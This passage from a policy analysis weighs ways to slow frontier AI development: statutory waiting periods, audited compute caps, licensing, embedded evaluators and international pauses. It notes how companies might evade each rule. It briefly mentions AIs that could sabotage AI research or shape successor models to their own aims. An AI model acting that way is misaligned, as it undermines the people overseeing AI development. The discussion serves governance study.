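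| What would end it | An international conference early in 1975 | A new government policy on such research |
| How long it lasted | 7 months | 38 months |
| Result | Safety rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger | Expert review of risky projects before funding |

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory respected the 1974 request to pause. The pause was short and had a foreseeable end, and the scientists who would have to follow the new rules helped write them at the Asilomar conference. The NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

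The government could enforce the 2014 pause only on research it funded, and could merely ask privately funded scientists to stop. The definition of covered research also caused trouble, because it depended on what an experiment could reasonably be expected to produce. In 2016 the NIH questioned whether the pause covered planned work on hybrid coronaviruses by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and its partners in Wuhan, then accepted the group's argument that it did not. The review system that replaced the pause did not settle the matter either, and in May 2025 the government again stopped funding dangerous gain-of-function work while it rewrote the policy.

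AI developers have much more to lose by waiting than scientists did in 1974. There was no genetic engineering industry then, and they could work on something else during the seven-month pause. But by 1977 money and prestige were at stake, and university researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results. Frontier AI companies also pay for their own research, so no funder can stop them by withholding a grant. On the other hand, a gain-of-function experiment needs only one well-equipped laboratory, while a frontier model needs many thousands of chips, which governments can count because they come from a handful of suppliers.

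### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's second essay on pacing proposes a US law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, roughly the access of an employee.
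4. For 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

The waiting period is the only element that would slow every company, however careful. The other elements produce information about risk or let the government act on it.

Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which the press obtained in October, had raised doubts about this position. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*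 (2026). Such a threshold would be hard to apply to a model whose main danger is that it speeds up AI research. In a reply to a critic, reported by 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei conceded that the draft should not have looked like a finished bill and that its limits on state laws were too broad. He promised that Anthropic would support all five principles.

Principles are also easier to write than the details needed to apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar plan from OpenAI for specifying the limits on state laws much more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would carry out assessments.

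### A waiting period set by law

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait starts when training ends (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). The wait Amodei proposes to require by law would last at least four times as long, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. A law would relieve some of that pressure, because American rivals would have to wait too.

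The law would need to define when training ends, because developers often keep improving a model for months with more reinforcement learning. A company could declare a model finished early and keep training it while the clock runs, or never declare it finished and let researchers use the versions saved along the way. To prevent both, the law could start a new clock for each saved version that is significantly more capable than the models already cleared for research.

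The law has to compare each new version with the best cleared model rather than with the previous version. Suppose a wait applies to any gain of more than 2 points on Anthropic's capability index, on which its models have recently gained about 29 points a year. At that rate, a company that saved a new version every 19 days would gain about 1.5 points each time, so it would never have to wait if the law compared each version with the one before it. The second new version would be about 3 points ahead of the best cleared model, so the wait would apply if the law used that comparison.

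A company could also get around the rule by using the new model to produce training data for an older model, which researchers could then use freely. The ban would therefore have to cover indirect help, and inspectors would need records of what the new model did during the wait.

A waiting period addresses the main weakness of withheld releases, which is that a company can immediately use an unreleased model to develop its successor. It also spares the company from deciding when to restart while under pressure from its rivals. Lifland and colleagues also think a wait of about nine months would postpone the point at which AIs could sabotage AI research or shape the next model to serve their own aims.

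But the company can still train, sell the new model and buy chips while it waits. If the agency doesn't act in time, the waiting period ends even if nobody understands the model any better. The agency would need test results well before the deadline, and the law should specify what happens if the agency hasn't decided by then. A short automatic extension would protect the public better than automatic approval, though companies would want a limit on how often the agency could use it.

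### A compute cap with audited disclosure

A compute cap limits research directly, but enforcing it requires knowing what the chips are used for. Dean and Larsen propose a procedure in which each company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, the type of chip, how long it ran, which model and data it used, and whether the results feed into training. People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Since chips differ in speed, the company converts its totals into a common unit. It also estimates how much capacity stood idle. The company regularly publishes the share of compute in each category, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

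The sorting is the weak point. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit they cannot define such work precisely. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it both more capable and safer. A company could describe such experiments as safety research. It could also rent chips to a friendly firm to run the experiments and count this as serving customers, or leave a data centre out of the log.

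Some of this cheating would do limited damage. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts its capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power and spends 11 per cent on other research. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour unchanged, capabilities research slows to 58 per cent of its former speed. If the company secretly used the entire 11 per cent for capabilities research as well, that speed would rise to 71 per cent, undoing about a third of the slowdown. Disguising research as work for customers could undo much more, because customers account for half of the company's computing power. Auditors should therefore check large customers first.

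A cap expressed as a share of computing power also loosens as the company's total grows. Reducing research's share from 66 to 15 per cent cuts the computing power available for research by a factor of 4.4. If the total grows 2.8-fold a year, after about 17 months researchers will have as much as they had before the cap. To keep the cap equally tight, the regulator would have to lower the share every year or set the limit as a fixed amount.

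Lifland and colleagues offer a way to avoid arguing about what counts as safety research. They would require companies to reserve a minimum share of their computing power for outside customers and to spend perhaps 25 per cent on research whose code and results they must publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used this research to advance capabilities would be sharing its discoveries with competitors. The drawback is that foreign developers could also read the published work.

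Audited disclosure would have made the pauses of 2026 much easier to judge. Outsiders could have seen how much of OpenAI's research stopped in August, and whether Anthropic moved chips from its delayed training run to experiments. Companies could start publishing such figures now. Dean and Larsen expect that a tested procedure would make a later law quicker to write. But a cap does not stop researchers from finding better methods with their remaining computing power, or prevent anyone from stealing those methods.

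### Licensing and embedded evaluators

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains, uses or releases certain models. Embedded evaluators instead check whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. They can warn, but in Amodei's plan the government does the blocking. Two Anthropic proposals from June 2026 divide the work in a similar way. Under *Policy on the AI Exponential*, every frontier developer would engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) would make developers answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results.

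Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank examiners have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator invited by a company can embarrass it, which may be enough to get a faulty monitor fixed but probably not to stop a training run worth billions of dollars.

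A company could manipulate its evaluation by choosing evaluators who rarely find fault, or by giving them access to documents but not to the meetings where managers make decisions. A regulator could prevent some of this by assigning the evaluators, paying them from a fee on all developers, and letting them report directly to the regulator.

Even an independent evaluator would need a standard. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule that companies must cause less than a 1 per cent existential risk per month. A risk of 1 per cent a month comes to about 11 per cent over a year, an annual figure few people would accept. No one can measure such a risk precisely enough to tell 1 per cent from 3, and safety cases face the same difficulty. Lifland thinks contested judgements about blocking models are unavoidable, but that the government should still have the power to block them, because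 the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

David Sacks rejects licensing for other reasons. He calls it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicts long queues for approval and a disadvantage in competing with China (Fortune, 2026). More staff and fixed deadlines could shorten the queues. The disadvantage depends on how long approval takes and how often a company needs it.

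Licensing stops companies from judging their own cases, but it could also recreate the problems of June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline through a private letter. Amodei therefore wants a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary, secret decisions. It is unclear how much a government could do without a new law. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could already require companies to slow down with little preparation, but a reader on the AI Futures Project's site replied that no law allows this. The June order shows that officials can find a legal basis quickly, but that it may be doubtful.

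### A pause across companies and countries

Two days after the White House announced its voluntary reviews in June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described what a wider pause would require. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. If all this existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". Anthropic stated an expectation rather than a promise, but the conditions are clear enough for others to hold the company to them.

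According to the Anthropic report, verifying compliance is harder than detecting a violation, and even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many innocent uses, and whoever cheats could take the lead. As a precedent, the report cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and stationed inspectors outside each other's factories. The two countries opened talks in 1981 and signed the treaty in 1987.

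Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) objects that AI companies can release many generations of models in six years. The Chinese analysis adds that no independent body exists to do the verifying, and that a growing part of American AI work is moving onto classified military networks, which foreign inspectors could hardly access. It also argues that no agreement could cover all the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. This last objection is weaker for a pause limited to frontier models, because hardly any of those groups have enough chips to build one.

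Carlsmith also sees the chip supply chain as a source of leverage. He divides safe development into three abilities: learning to build each new level of AI safely, judging how risky the next step is, and holding back when necessary. Carlsmith argues that people who admit survival might depend on holding back need a plan for that case. But an international regime could also do harm by concentrating control of AI in a few hands or helping authoritarian governments gain ground. Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about domestic rules, though still fairly pessimistic.

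Better methods could also weaken an agreement over time. Suppose a country hides chips equal to 10 per cent of the computing power behind the best model at the time of a halt. If methods keep improving 3.6-fold a year, as in the earlier overhang example, the country could match that model in under two years. With 1 per cent, it would need about three and a half years. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, and at half the pace these times would double. An agreement therefore lasts longer if it restricts experiments as well as the largest training runs.

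The AI Futures Project has published an international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which countries agree to limit the pace of frontier AI development before any of them seriously regulates its own companies. The project's members have since suggested that the United States might do better to start with domestic rules and extend them to other countries later, since the same waiting periods and compute limits could work both domestically and internationally. Lifland would also accept Plan S, a stricter agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The institute's 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, and would monitor any cluster with more than about 16 advanced chips. If China refused any deal, the fallback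 would be a Plan B that includes efforts to slow China down.

#### Whether a domestic slowdown is enough

Amodei also wants coordination with China, and the White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads the second essay as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland disagrees because he thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help.

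They differ mainly on how much time safety work needs. Lifland wants many years, far more than the American lead provides. Export controls could lengthen that lead, and Amodei supports three bills for that purpose. But tighter controls could also make China less willing to negotiate.

A domestic rule is worth having in either case. It would give American inspectors practice, slow Chinese developers who copy American models, and show other governments a working procedure. It should require Congress to reconsider it on a set date or when the lead reaches a measured size, so that a rule designed to last a year does not stay in force for ten by default.

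### Flawed rules and impossible ones

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects the government to try to slow AI soon and fears it will do so badly. Nobody has agreed on what pacing means in practice. If fast progress or another incident alarms politicians before someone works out the details, Leicht expects them to choose something blunt, such as shutting down a laboratory or two, banning new models, or ordering companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues recommend the last of these as a temporary first step because it is simple to enforce. Leicht would prefer to prepare input limits, safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and combine them in sequence.

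Limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily. That is true of rules that depend on sorting research jobs, but a count of chips is much harder to game. Leicht also argues that slower progress gives society, including the people who defend computer systems, time to adapt, so governments may feel less need to take control of the industry later. This argument could win over opponents of regulation.

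Others think no international pause could hold. The analyst Rob Enderle called enforcing one "practically impossible" because of the economic and national security stakes, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* uses game theory to argue this. Countries keep agreements when continued cooperation is worth more than what they could gain by cheating. The essay argues that this works for nuclear weapons because nobody can win a nuclear war in secret and the contest never ends, but that the first country to reach superintelligence might end the contest for good.

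In the prisoner's dilemma table from the discussion of lone pauses, each side gets 3 a round if both stop, 1 if both race, and 4 for racing alone. Suppose the two sides play repeatedly, and one act of cheating leads both to race from then on. Each side then does better by stopping if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. If racing alone is worth 40 instead of 4, that chance has to be at least about 95 per cent.

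The essay adds that a country can't know how likely its rival is to cheat, so it should choose the option whose worst outcome it would regret least. A country that pauses might regret it forever, while one that cheats risks only sanctions or an attack. The essay concludes that cheating is the rational choice however dangerous superintelligence may be.

This conclusion assumes that the winning country benefits. A commenter replied that the AI might win instead, in which case the country that cheated would lose everything along with everyone else. Cheating and pausing would then carry equal worst-case regret, and the argument would favour neither. The essay also concedes in a footnote that its reasoning is open to challenge if the penalty for cheating is something like a nuclear war. To make a pause verifiable, the commenter suggested that countries not build the most advanced chip factories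 or giant data centres, which are hard to hide. The author agreed that this would be easier to check than software, but answered that a breakthrough might let someone reach a dangerous capability with fewer chips.

That reply is right that inspectors cannot rule out a new idea, though they can make cheating slow and expensive for years. A pause that only has to last two or three years could survive with imperfect verification. One meant to last decades would need much stricter limits on chips and research, and a plan for when somebody evades them.

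### A checklist for judging a proposed slowdown

1. **What exactly stops?** Ask separately about pretraining, reinforcement learning, small experiments, internal use and release. If only the release stops, research may speed up.
2. **How much later will dangerous capabilities arrive?** Subtract whatever the developer can make up with extra chips and better methods, then check how soon the nearest rival would get there.
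3. **What will people do with the time?** Look for named repairs or research, with tests that they could fail.
4. **Who else has to stop?** If the answer is nobody, there should be a deadline for others to join and a plan in case they don't.
5. **Who checks, and what can they see?** An auditor needs records of what ran on which chips, and the freedom to report bad news to somebody who can act on it.
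6. **How would a clever company comply without slowing down?** Try relabelling the research, splitting one large improvement into several small ones, or moving the work to a partner.
7. **What ends it?** Find out who decides, what evidence they need and what happens if they can't agree.
8. **What happens on the first day afterwards?** Without a limit on the next training run, progress may jump.
9. **Who can change the terms?** A company that can rewrite its promise overnight has promised very little.
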